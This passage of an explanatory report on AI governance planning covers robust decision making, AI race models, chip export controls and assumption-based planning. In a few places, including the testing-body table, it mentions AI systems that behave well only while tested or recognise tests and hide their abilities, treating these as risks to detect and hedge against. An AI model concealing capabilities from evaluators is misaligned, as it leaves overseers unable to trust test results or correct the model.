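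Four searches of arXiv, where AI researchers commonly post their papers, found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that runs RDM on a question of AI governance. The searches were not exhaustive, so one may exist. The relevant papers they found mostly encourage the use of RDM or simulation. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM to governments that must choose among more emergency capabilities than they can afford. It warns that without such a process, governments may simply react to whichever risk has their attention. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) outlines a "policy simulation laboratory" in which simulated organisations adapt to proposed rules, so that analysts can look for rules that undermine one another or increase the harm they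 target.

The closest thing to an application is *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), which studies three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone, members of the public had suggested 31 actions, which can form more than two billion (2³¹) packages. The researchers searched for good packages with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better ones.

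The researchers scored each package by having a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the package were in force. A model trained to match public ratings then estimated how much less severe and widespread the harm had become. The score also included each action's cost and public support. When the researchers weighted these factors equally, the algorithm chose a few cheap, popular actions, but when they prioritized reducing harm, it chose many more actions.

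Barnett and colleagues searched among billions of policy packages and tested each against the same three stories, all set in the United States about five years ahead. An RDM study would usually compare far fewer policies in far more futures. The scores also measure how harmful the stories seem to readers, which the researchers distinguish from actual harm. A planner could use their method to draw up candidate goals, but not to test whether a goal would hold up if timelines or alignment difficulty changed.

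### Counting the futures that are good enough

An RDM analysis can end with the map of failures and trade-offs. Lempert and his colleagues have written that "RDM does not determine the best strategy". But they also favour robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that performs acceptably across the widest range of futures. This is the idea behind the threshold count in a scenario matrix. Another version means choosing the policy whose expected value is acceptable under the most probability estimates.

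Mogensen and Thorstad see the rule's main appeal as protection against a bad best guess. A planner who maximises expected value has to settle on one set of probabilities, even if her evidence fits many. The policy that looks best under those probabilities could be disastrous under others she had no good reason to reject.

As an example, the table gives the expected value of each option in the earlier choice between testing staff, export controls and treaty-verification research, again assuming that hard and easy alignment are equally likely.

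| Chance of short timelines | Testing staff | Export controls | Verification research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | −0.7 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

As before, a planner whose best guess is 60% would choose export controls. But her evidence may allow anything from 20% to 80%, and the controls do harm at the lower end of that range. Under robust satisficing with a threshold of 2 points, the controls are acceptable from 50% upwards, which is half of her range. Verification research is acceptable up to 70%, which is five-sixths of the range, so she would choose verification research. If her best guess is right, she loses only 0.4 points.

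### Probabilities through the back door

Measuring "five-sixths of the range" gives every percentage point between 20% and 80% equal weight, which amounts to a probability distribution over probabilities, even though the calculation seems to avoid choosing a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad apply to such cases Leonard Savage's old argument that anyone who has probabilities for the possible estimates can average them into a single estimate. Here the average is 50%, and the planner would also have chosen verification research if she had taken 50% as her best guess and maximised expected value.

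Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. Perhaps no single estimate is correct, because the evidence supports only a vague opinion somewhere between 20% and 80%. The range would then describe that opinion, and measuring part of it would not mean giving a probability that the true estimate lies there. They are unsure how persuasive this is. RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists but nobody knows it.

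The reply does not work when analysts count futures, as they more often do. Only one future will happen, so weighting futures equally looks very much like treating them as equally probable. A planner who picks the policy with acceptable outcomes in the most futures makes the same choice as one who gives every future an equal chance, values each acceptable outcome at 1 and each unacceptable one at 0, and maximises expected value.

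The choice of range can therefore determine which plan looks better. Suppose a slow plan fails if transformative AI arrives within three years, because it needs time to set up, and a short-lived plan fails if AI takes more than eight years, because political support runs out. If analysts spread their runs evenly over timelines from 0 to 10 years, the slow plan fails in 30% of runs and the short-lived plan in 20%. If they extend the range to 20 years, the failure rates become 15% and 60%, so the slow plan now looks better.

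The limits of three and eight years stay the same in both cases. This makes scenario discovery more trustworthy than a count of successes, at least when the boundaries are this clear. Analysts should report where each plan fails and let readers apply their own probabilities, as Robalino and Lempert did with their chart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives compatible advice to use forecasts to organise scenarios, not as single figures to optimise around. If analysts want to name a winning plan, they should first check that it still wins with other reasonable ranges.

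### Why settle for "good enough"

Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to elections to argue for counting the cases in which a policy is acceptable, instead of only those in which it is the best. In the analogy, each probability estimate is a voter. If each voter supports only its favourite policy, similar policies can split the vote.

In the earlier table, verification research is the best goal over about 62% of the planner's range and export controls over about 38%. Suppose she lists two versions of verification research, one slightly better when the chance of short timelines is low and the other when it is high. Each might be best over 31% of the range, so export controls would win. If voters can approve every policy that reaches 2 points, both versions keep their support and the result doesn't depend on how finely the planner divides her options.

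This protection works only if the threshold is fixed. RDM studies commonly define an acceptable policy as one with low regret, as Groves and Lempert did in their California study. As with minimax regret, adding another option to that study could have changed the result for the base plan. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe, since a climate disaster that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

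A fixed threshold still ignores differences that don't cross it, as the threshold count does. If every policy leaves the world below the threshold in futures with very hard alignment, those futures have no effect on the choice, even if one policy would halve the damage. Regret would reflect that difference. For AI, it therefore seems better to calculate both measures and look closely at any future where they disagree.

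We are unlikely to learn from experience which rule is better. Mogensen and Thorstad note that studies of RDM have examined how people use and perceive the tools, and that the long-term results of the decisions are decades away.

### Running a model that nobody trusts

The carbon study could draw on economic theory and fifty years of data. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI development, companies, governments and safety research affect one another, so a sceptic may see little point in running a doubtful model thousands of times.

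RDM grew out of a similar dispute. In the early 1980s RAND was investing heavily in computer simulations of combat. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force spent about two months sailing south, and everyone knew which forces would meet. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions.

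Steven Bankes, also at RAND, answered this in 1993 by distinguishing two kinds of model. Some bring together well-tested knowledge and can stand in for the real system. Others are exploratory, and analysts use them to work out what follows from many sets of assumptions without claiming that any one set is true. On this view, the testing-body model is useful if it shows that a larger team of test writers cannot make up for slow hiring, even if it doesn't predict when transformative AI will arrive.

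The answer works for uncertain numbers but less well for missing mechanisms, because sampling can only vary inputs that someone has thought to include. In the small model at the start of this section, a testing body with up-to-date tests always succeeds because the model has no input for AI systems that behave well only while someone is testing them. Running the model more times would not reveal that danger. Nordström (2021) argues in *AI under great uncertainty* that policymakers deciding whether to use AI in public services may not have identified all the options or consequences. Such gaps are at least as likely for transformative AI.

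Analysts can reduce this problem by running several models built by people who disagree. For example, one team that expects AI systems to deceive their testers and another that doesn't could each build a model, and a planner could then look for policies that do well in both. The planner would still lack the historical check available to Robalino and Lempert, who required their simulations to reproduce economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000 and did not allow new technologies to spread faster than any had before. Even with those limits, projected emissions for the middle of the century varied by up to a factor of ten. Applying the same limit on the speed of change to an AI model could rule out a fast takeoff by assumption, but without any limit the range of speeds would depend on the analysts' judgement.

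RDM is therefore more promising for narrow questions about AI policy than for the whole transition. Governments have records of how long it takes to hire technical staff, and anyone can count the months between model releases. An analyst could simulate those parts of the testing body's work and consider a few levels of alignment difficulty separately, by hand. This would make the model cheaper to build, and a suitable simulation is often too expensive for RDM to be practical.

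A single large model shared by many organisations would carry another risk, which the 2026 proposal acknowledges. Think tanks that plan separately tend to make different mistakes, so one may be ready for an event that surprises the others. If they all adapted the same simulation, they could all be unprepared for a danger it left out.

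## Sign analysis: when the same goal helps in one scenario and harms in another

Most planners lack the staff and time to build several simulations, but they can often work out by hand whether a goal might do harm, and under what conditions. Sign analysis does this by splitting a goal's effect into causal paths, the separate chains of events that lead from the goal to the outcome. Some paths help and others harm. A goal has a sign flip if the harmful paths start to outweigh the helpful ones, or the reverse, once some feature of the world passes a certain value.

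### Adding up the paths

The planner lists every path she can think of, gives each a sign and a rough size in each scenario, and adds them up. She then looks for the parameter value at which the total crosses zero.

In this hypothetical example, a rule requires AI companies to publish how capable their unreleased models are. Two companies lead the field, and the scenarios differ in how far one is ahead of the other. The scores are invented.

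| Path | Companies level | One company ten months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Officials prepare for what is coming | +1 | +1 |
| Companies skip more or fewer safety tests | −8 | +2 |
| Total, V | −7 | +3 |

If the companies are level, each learns that skipping a few tests could win the race, but a company that is ten months behind learns that it can't catch up, so it has less reason to skip tests.

Suppose the effect on testing improves by one point for each month of lead. The total is then L − 7, where L is the lead in months, so the rule does harm when the lead is under seven months and helps when it is longer. If someone thinks the −8 should be −4 but accepts the same improvement per month, the sign changes at three months instead. People who disagree about the total can then see which path they disagree about, which they could not see from a single score in a matrix cell.

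The planner can add the paths' scores only if the paths don't affect one another. If officials used the published figures to stop companies from skipping tests, for example, the planner would have to score the two paths together.

### The break-even probability

The planner may not know how large the lead is. Let p be the probability of the scenario where the goal helps, B its benefit there, and H the size of its harm otherwise. Its expected value is

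pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive only if

p > H/(B + H)

For the disclosure rule, B = 3 and H = 7, so p must be above 0.7. A planner who sees a 60% chance that one company is well ahead should oppose the rule, even though she thinks it would probably help, because its expected value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 7 = −1. If the rule also lowers the outcome's value by c points in both scenarios, p must be above (H + c)/(B + H). If c is 1, the break-even probability rises from 70% to 80%.

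A goal can help in four of five equally likely scenarios and still do harm on average. If it is worth +3 in each of the four and −15 in the fifth, the average is (12 − 15)/5 = −0.6. A planner who counted only the scenarios where the goal helps would give it a success rate of 80%.

A goal that passes the break-even test is better than doing nothing, but it may still be worse than another goal. In the earlier scenario matrix, export controls pass the test when the chance of short timelines is above 28%, but they beat verification research only when it is above 57%.

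### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

The idea that publicity could lead rivals to take more risks comes from formal models of technology races. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

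Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team will therefore undercut the leader if

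s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

To prevent this, the leader sets its safety level to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether a rival is close, so it bases its risk-taking on its own capability. Weak teams take large risks and strong teams take more care. The winner is therefore dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, the winner is dangerous whenever the contest is close, even if both teams are strong.

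Applying the paper's formulas to two teams with μ = 2 gives these chances of disaster.

| Enmity, e | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 33% | 42% |

Sharing information makes the race more dangerous when enmity is above about 0.29. Below that, it makes the race safer, because even a modest lead lets the leader take full precautions. Risk is lowest if neither team knows even its own capability.

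The size of each effect matters as well as its sign. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capabilities. Reducing the number of teams from five to two cuts the chance of disaster from 44% to 19% if μ = 2, but raises it from 4.0% to 4.7% if μ = 4. Because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss, a planner who is unsure which value of μ is right should favour fewer teams if there is even a 3% chance that μ = 2.

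In this model the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, with a parameter m that sets how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62% chance of winning if m = 1 and 95% if m = 6. In the paper's main example, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a state little, so even close rivals take more care.

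Races may become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing key results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States then spent heavily to build a bomb quickly. If AI follows this pattern, a disclosure rule could help early in the race and do harm near the end.

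Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare four historical cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the United States built missiles quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a small gap, and the United States hurried a satellite into orbit four months later. The four cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because there is only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy.

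In a newer model, secrecy has the opposite effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Both face a risk of disaster once the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily. If the risk is high enough, self-interested firms can hold back without government intervention. But if each can hide its progress until it deploys a model, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain.

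Armstrong and colleagues leave out this benefit of openness because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't respond to one another. A planner considering the disclosure rule therefore needs to know whether the companies would still have time to react to what they learned. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fits this view, since verification in its model slows the race during development but adds instability in the final sprint.

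### How soon the race can be won

Safety regulation can also help in one race and do harm in another. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds, in which developers earn a little each round and the winner takes a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe ones move at a higher speed, s, but lose everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

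In a short race, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p, so on average they earn s(1 − p) times as much per round. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if p > 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so safe behaviour spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

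| Chance of disaster | What developers do in a short race | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners, and gain from it as a group | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Cut corners, though all would gain from safety | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Act safely anyway | None |

In a long race, steady earnings matter more than the distant prize, and safe behaviour usually prevails. Developers may then be too cautious. Han and colleagues find that when the chance of disaster is fairly low, encouraging risk-taking, for example by monitoring less, would raise average earnings. A rule that a regulator chose for a short race could therefore do harm if the race turned out to be long.

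However, this change of sign depends heavily on whose losses the planner counts. The model measures welfare by the developers' own earnings. The researchers also test disasters that the racers share, but for advanced AI most of the victims could be people outside the race. If each developer's disaster also caused outsiders losses worth ten times the winnings it destroyed, including those losses in the formula would lower the 33% threshold to about 3%. Enforcing safety would then still be harmful in some short races, but very few.

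### Safety knowledge that backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that even sharing safety research with a rival can do harm through risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. If states are holding back from the riskiest version of a technology, a safety improvement may lead them to use it.

Suppose a state can deploy a weak AI weapon with a 2% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance. It will accept up to 10 extra percentage points of risk for the extra power, so it chooses the weak one. Researchers then cut the powerful weapon's risk to 10%, so the state switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. If they had cut the risk to 1%, the switch would have made everyone safer. Either improvement would also make a state that was already using the powerful weapon safer, so sharing safety research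 may do more good between bitter rivals than between cautious ones.

Fudenberg and Koh's model separates two kinds of safety progress that have opposite effects on racing. If safety research raises the threshold faster, firms find it easier to hold back. But if exceeding the threshold becomes less dangerous, they have less reason to hold back.

Attaching conditions may prevent the backfire. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. They find that such a deal can sometimes sustain itself, depending on the gap between leader and laggard.

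### Chip export controls under different timelines

American controls on the export of advanced AI chips to China can both help and harm. They leave Chinese developers with less computing power, which may give American companies a longer lead. They also encourage China to build its own chips, cost American suppliers sales, and may make it harder to reach agreements on AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) considers timelines fundamental to this debate, and says controls could give the United States and its allies a strategic advantage if transformative AI is two or three years away.

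Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues for looser controls if superintelligence is not near, because strict ones shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. Its February claim that AI progress had levelled off now looks weak, since METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up. But the conditional argument still holds for anyone who expects long timelines.

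China's chip industry is growing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, the company said in October that its chips were outselling those of Nvidia, the leading American supplier, in China.

The controls did not necessarily cause this growth, though. The value difference, V, requires a comparison with what would have happened without them. ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов* reports such a comparison for 2026 by analysts at Bernstein. They forecast that Huawei would have 55–60% of the Chinese market if the United States blocked Nvidia's H200 chip, and 45–48% if it allowed sales. On these figures, Huawei would lead either way, and blocking the H200 would add 7–15 percentage points to its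 share.

Chinese chips do not yet make up for the lack of American ones. Huawei has admitted that it can't meet demand even within China, and Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of one chip by 60%. Inc. Russia also reports that leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run the trained models. So the controls probably still limit Chinese AI. That benefit should shrink as Chinese chip production grows. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years.

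The evidence from AI models is harder to interpret. The estimate behind the Institute for Progress recommendations put American models about eight months ahead. Brookings counters that the Chinese company Zhipu used only Chinese chips to build GLM-5, which has similar coding abilities to American systems. Neither claim shows how large the gap would be without controls. An eight-month gap could mean that the controls are failing, or that they are the only reason China has not caught up.

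#### Which timelines favour controls

Chip controls are usually thought to help if timelines are short and harm if they are long, but very short timelines may be an exception. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* judged that China had enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. If trends continue, one run could need millions by 2030. Controls might therefore do little to stop China from training a leading model in the next year, but much more to stop it later in the decade.

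A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum reached a similar point. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that chip factories take too long to build to matter under short timelines, and that under long timelines the winners will be the countries that use AI best. A specialist in chip policy replied that this argument left out the years between 2025 and 2035, when a tenfold advantage in computing power would let the United States run ten times as many AI agents even if China's models were equally good. He accepted that China could largely catch up in chipmaking after 2035. After further discussion, the post's author conceded that export controls would probably matter, but remained unsure how much.

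Putting these arguments together gives a rough path table.

| Path | AI within about two years | AI between about 2029 and 2035 | AI after 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing power in China | Modest effect | Large effect | Small effect if China catches up |
| Stronger Chinese chip industry | Too late to matter | Some harm | Most harm |
| Harder to reach agreements | Harm if cooperation is urgent | Some harm | Some harm |
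| Likely total | Unclear | Best case for controls | Probably negative |

The total could change sign twice, and a planner who compared only "short" and "long" timelines would miss this. Even the middle column is positive only if American companies use their lead to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research and draws people away from it. If American companies keep racing however large their lead is, less computing power in China may increase American power without reducing the risk of disaster.

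*How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI* (Miller, 2025) assesses the controls by the usual measures of success: China's chipmaking ability, the quality of its models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. These measures show how strong some of the causal paths are, but a planner still has to decide whether a weaker Chinese AI industry makes the transition to advanced AI go better.

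#### Enforcement and timing

Critics also doubt that the controls can work for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites reports of widespread smuggling, including through Malaysia and Singapore. Supporters reply that the aim is to limit China's supply enough to keep an advantage, which doesn't require stopping every chip. Smuggling still means the good case must be more likely for the controls to be worthwhile. If controls are worth 6 points in the good case and −2 in the bad one, their expected value is positive only if the good case is more than 25% likely. If smuggling halves the benefit and the harm stays the same, that threshold rises to 40%.

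Removing the controls would not undo all of their effects. ServerNews reports that by the time Washington agreed to allow H200 sales in December 2025, an earlier ban on a weaker chip had already led Beijing to push companies towards domestic suppliers. Nvidia later shipped small batches of the H200 to China, but these brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. A planner deciding now whether to keep the controls should therefore count only the further push they would give Chinese chipmakers, not the push they have already given. Keeping the controls could be right even if imposing them was a mistake.

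### What specialists said in 2022

A survey can show whether this kind of disagreement extends to other goals. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023) reports on one that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran in October and November 2022, commissioned by Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with knowledge of AI governance how they would feel about funders supporting each of 53 intermediate goals, and received 107 responses.

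The public announcement does not include how often respondents judged a goal harmful. It links to a separate summary of the results, which readers may use only under a sharing policy. The survey is good evidence that funders took the question seriously, but the announcement does not show how much specialists disagreed about whether any particular goal would help or harm.

The wording would also complicate any count of negative answers. Someone might oppose funding a goal they think is helpful because the money would do more good elsewhere. A future survey could ask separately whether achieving the goal would help, how much, and in which scenarios. It should also publish the full distribution of answers, because an average of zero could mean that everyone thinks a goal is useless, or that half expect it to prevent a disaster and half expect it to cause one.

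### Missing paths and unclear signs

The race models show that the sign of a goal's effect can flip, but not where it would flip in the real world. Nobody can measure whether enmity between two AI companies is above or below 0.29, and Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify. The models are more useful for finding paths that a planner might have missed, such as a close rival cutting corners.

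Models also leave out paths, and one missing path can reverse a result. Adding the chance to respond to a rival changed the case for openness, and counting harm to outsiders nearly removed the case against regulation. A planner who relies on a single model should check whether it leaves out anything that real companies or governments do all the time, such as negotiating. If it does, she should add that path before trusting the sign.

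A goal whose sign remains unclear is different from one that has no effect, even if both have an expected value of zero. A goal that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 may deserve more research, because learning which is true could lead to a clear gain or prevent a disaster.

The planner may also be able to redesign the goal to remove the harmful path. For example, companies could report the capabilities of their unreleased models confidentially to the government testing body instead of publishing them. Under the invented scores for the disclosure rule, officials would still gain the +1 from being prepared, and the companies would learn nothing new about each other. The goal would then be worth +1 whether the race was close or not. The redesign would give up the +2 when one company is far ahead, along with any help that openness would have given companies trying to hold back together.

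## Finding hidden assumptions behind goals that look robust

A goal can look robust just because every scenario in the set includes the same favourable assumption. Confidential reporting, for example, avoids the harm that publication does in a close race, but whether the race is close or not, it helps only if officials read the reports and act on them. If both scenarios include the assumption that officials will do so, comparing them won't reveal that the goal depends on it.

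### Many scenarios, one test

CFG recommends that European governments hire AI experts in all five of its scenarios. Officials would need expertise to manage the spread of AI in Plateau, regulate dominant companies in Big AI, assess dangers in Arms Race and Take-off, and design agreements in Diplomacy. Each of these benefits requires ministers to listen to the experts, so if they don't, the benefits are lost in all five scenarios. CFG notes separately that expertise must come with decision-making authority to be effective, but its robustness summary doesn't cover the case where a government hires experts and ignores them.

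Suppose the goal is useless unless a shared assumption, A, is true. Then

P(goal works) = P(A) × P(goal works, given A)

Testing the goal in more scenarios that all include A can only improve the planner's estimate of the last term. If there is a 60% chance that ministers will listen, and the five scenarios leave her 90% sure that hiring experts helps if they do, the goal has a 54% chance of working. If fifteen more scenarios raised the 90% to 99%, that chance would rise only to 59%, and no number of extra scenarios could raise it above 60%. If she could instead raise the chance that ministers listen to 80%, perhaps by giving the experts a formal role in decisions, the goal would have a 72% chance of working.

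Biologists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Because every manageable model of a population leaves something out, Levins (1966) proposed in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that biologists build several models with different simplifications and trust the results on which they agree. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Suppose one model of a fish stock leaves out the age of the fish and another leaves out the weather. If both predict that heavy fishing will destroy the stock, the prediction probably doesn't depend on either omission. But if both models also leave out migration, their agreement doesn't show what happens when new fish swim in from elsewhere.

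In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) rejected this use of agreement as evidence. According to Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, they concluded that robustness lacked a proper definition. If a scientist knows that at least one of her models is true, anything they all imply must also be true. The logical difficulty arises when all of them are false. They may then agree because of something real or because they share a mistake, and she can't tell which from their agreement alone.

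In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) replied that he had been describing the process of model building, not offering a formal proof. That is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to make progress, but it does not solve the problem of mistakes that the models share. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* points out that insights common to many models depend on the structure those models share. Levins later acknowledged that he hadn't addressed how to choose the models.

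AI scenarios can share hidden assumptions because the people who build them tend to read the same forecasts and talk to the same experts. A planner can find some of these assumptions by writing down why the goal succeeds in each scenario. If the same condition appears in every explanation, she should add a scenario where it fails. This method misses any condition she doesn't think to write down, and the conditions nobody has noticed are the more dangerous ones.

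### Listing what a plan rests on

RAND developed assumption-based planning to find the conditions a plan depends on. The method grew out of the US Army's attempts to plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends into a plausible future world. But trends predict little when the future is very uncertain, as planners were reminded when the Soviet empire collapsed. The RAND team instead started from the plan and asked what would have to be true for it to work.

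*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. Dewar's later book of the same name calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it. An assumption behind a governance goal is load-bearing if its failure would make the goal useless or harmful. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

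Dewar illustrates this with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the other person will be available is load-bearing on any occasion, but it is much more vulnerable before a first date than before a spouse's birthday. A planner may check the weather, the traffic and the car but overlook the assumption that the guest eats seafood.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the planner prepares a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold that indicates the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, like booking the table in advance. A hedging action prepares for its failure, like asking a neighbour whether his car would be free. For the government testing body, the result might look like this.

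| Load-bearing assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies let the body test models before release | A leading company decides that testing takes too long | A major release without a test | Make access a legal duty | Prepare tests for models already on sale |
| Tests reveal what a model can do | Models recognise tests and hide their abilities | A model does something that it failed to do when tested | Fund research on detecting concealment | Require other safeguards even after a good result |
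| Ministers act on the results | A new government has other priorities | A serious warning gets no response within a month | Agree in advance which results require action | Share results with allied governments |

Dewar and his co-authors say that a signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. The signpost in the middle row does badly by this standard, because a model that hides an ability well may not reveal it until the damage is done. The planner should therefore rely more on the hedging action in that row than on those in the other rows.

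To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which an assumption behind the plan has already failed, then planning again for that world. The resulting scenarios are relevant to the plan, while scenarios bought from consultants may have little to do with it. They won't cover every possibility, but they will cover the failures that would do the most damage.

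Dewar offers several ways to find unstated assumptions. One is to give outsiders a list presented as all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, since people who read a supposedly complete list often notice what is missing. Another is to look for new assumptions that the plan itself introduces. For example, a company that responds to a cheaper competitor by building a novel factory may now depend on interest rates staying stable for three years, which didn't matter before. Long success can also hide an assumption, because everyone in the organisation comes to accept it and forgets it was once a judgement.

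Two of Dewar's examples show what the method can achieve. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company's head of planning that the company seemed to be counting on an endless economic boom. He was surprised, but agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had finished considering one, so it was only partly prepared. In 1987, the team found that a proposed military doctrine relied on the United States keeping its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to address this openly, and the lead lasted, which shows that a vulnerable assumption won't necessarily fail.

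It is harder to establish whether the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term could prove it, and that even following a plan for years would prove little without a competing plan to compare it with. They instead judge the method by whether planners find it useful. But planners might well value a list of assumptions even if it omits the one that later causes their plan to fail.

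### Writing out a world in which the policy works

The AI Futures Project starts from success. In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposed that anyone with an AI policy should try to write a plausible, step-by-step story in which it makes the world better. The gaps that appear in the story then point to the assumptions. The group describes six kinds of weakness that this can expose:

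- **Applause lights** are proposals that appeal to values nobody opposes and contain little else. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI may not have decided who would build it or who would vote.
- **Bad analogies** carry over lessons from cases that differ in some vital way. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but it will not help much if AI can also do the jobs for which people retrain.
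- **Unexamined consequences** follow when a plan stops at its goal. The writer Gwern asks people who want to beat China to AGI what they would do with the lead in the year before China caught up.
- **Optimistic assumptions** often involve actors who ignore their own incentives, such as countries that sign an AI treaty and never look for a way out.
- **Inconsistencies** arise when one part of the story needs something that an earlier part didn't provide.
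- **Missing what is important** means solving a different problem. Suppose an AI company suspects that its best system is misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. A law that makes the company liable for damage does little to resolve that dilemma.

The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. A reader objected that this assumes too much rationality, since ego and whim also drive political leaders. The group had already accepted that actors may behave suboptimally, but wanted the writer to explain why they do. The equilibrium question works best as a prompt to look for hidden assumptions. If a treaty survives only because a president forgets that he could gain by breaking it, the writer has found one.

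The group's best evidence that the exercise is useful is a change it made to its own plan. In a draft, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then realised that a reliable agreement would need technology for checking each side's data centres, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and as a result gave verification research a higher priority in the present.

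CFG and the Institute for Progress also recommend work on verification, which makes the goal look robust across three different analyses. But much of its value in all three depends on the United States and China wanting a deal. CFG says outright that success requires both countries to take part. Sharing this assumption makes the three recommendations weaker evidence that the goal is robust, and a planner should ask how useful the research would be if the two countries never reached a deal. It might still help governments check that domestic companies keep their promises, for example.

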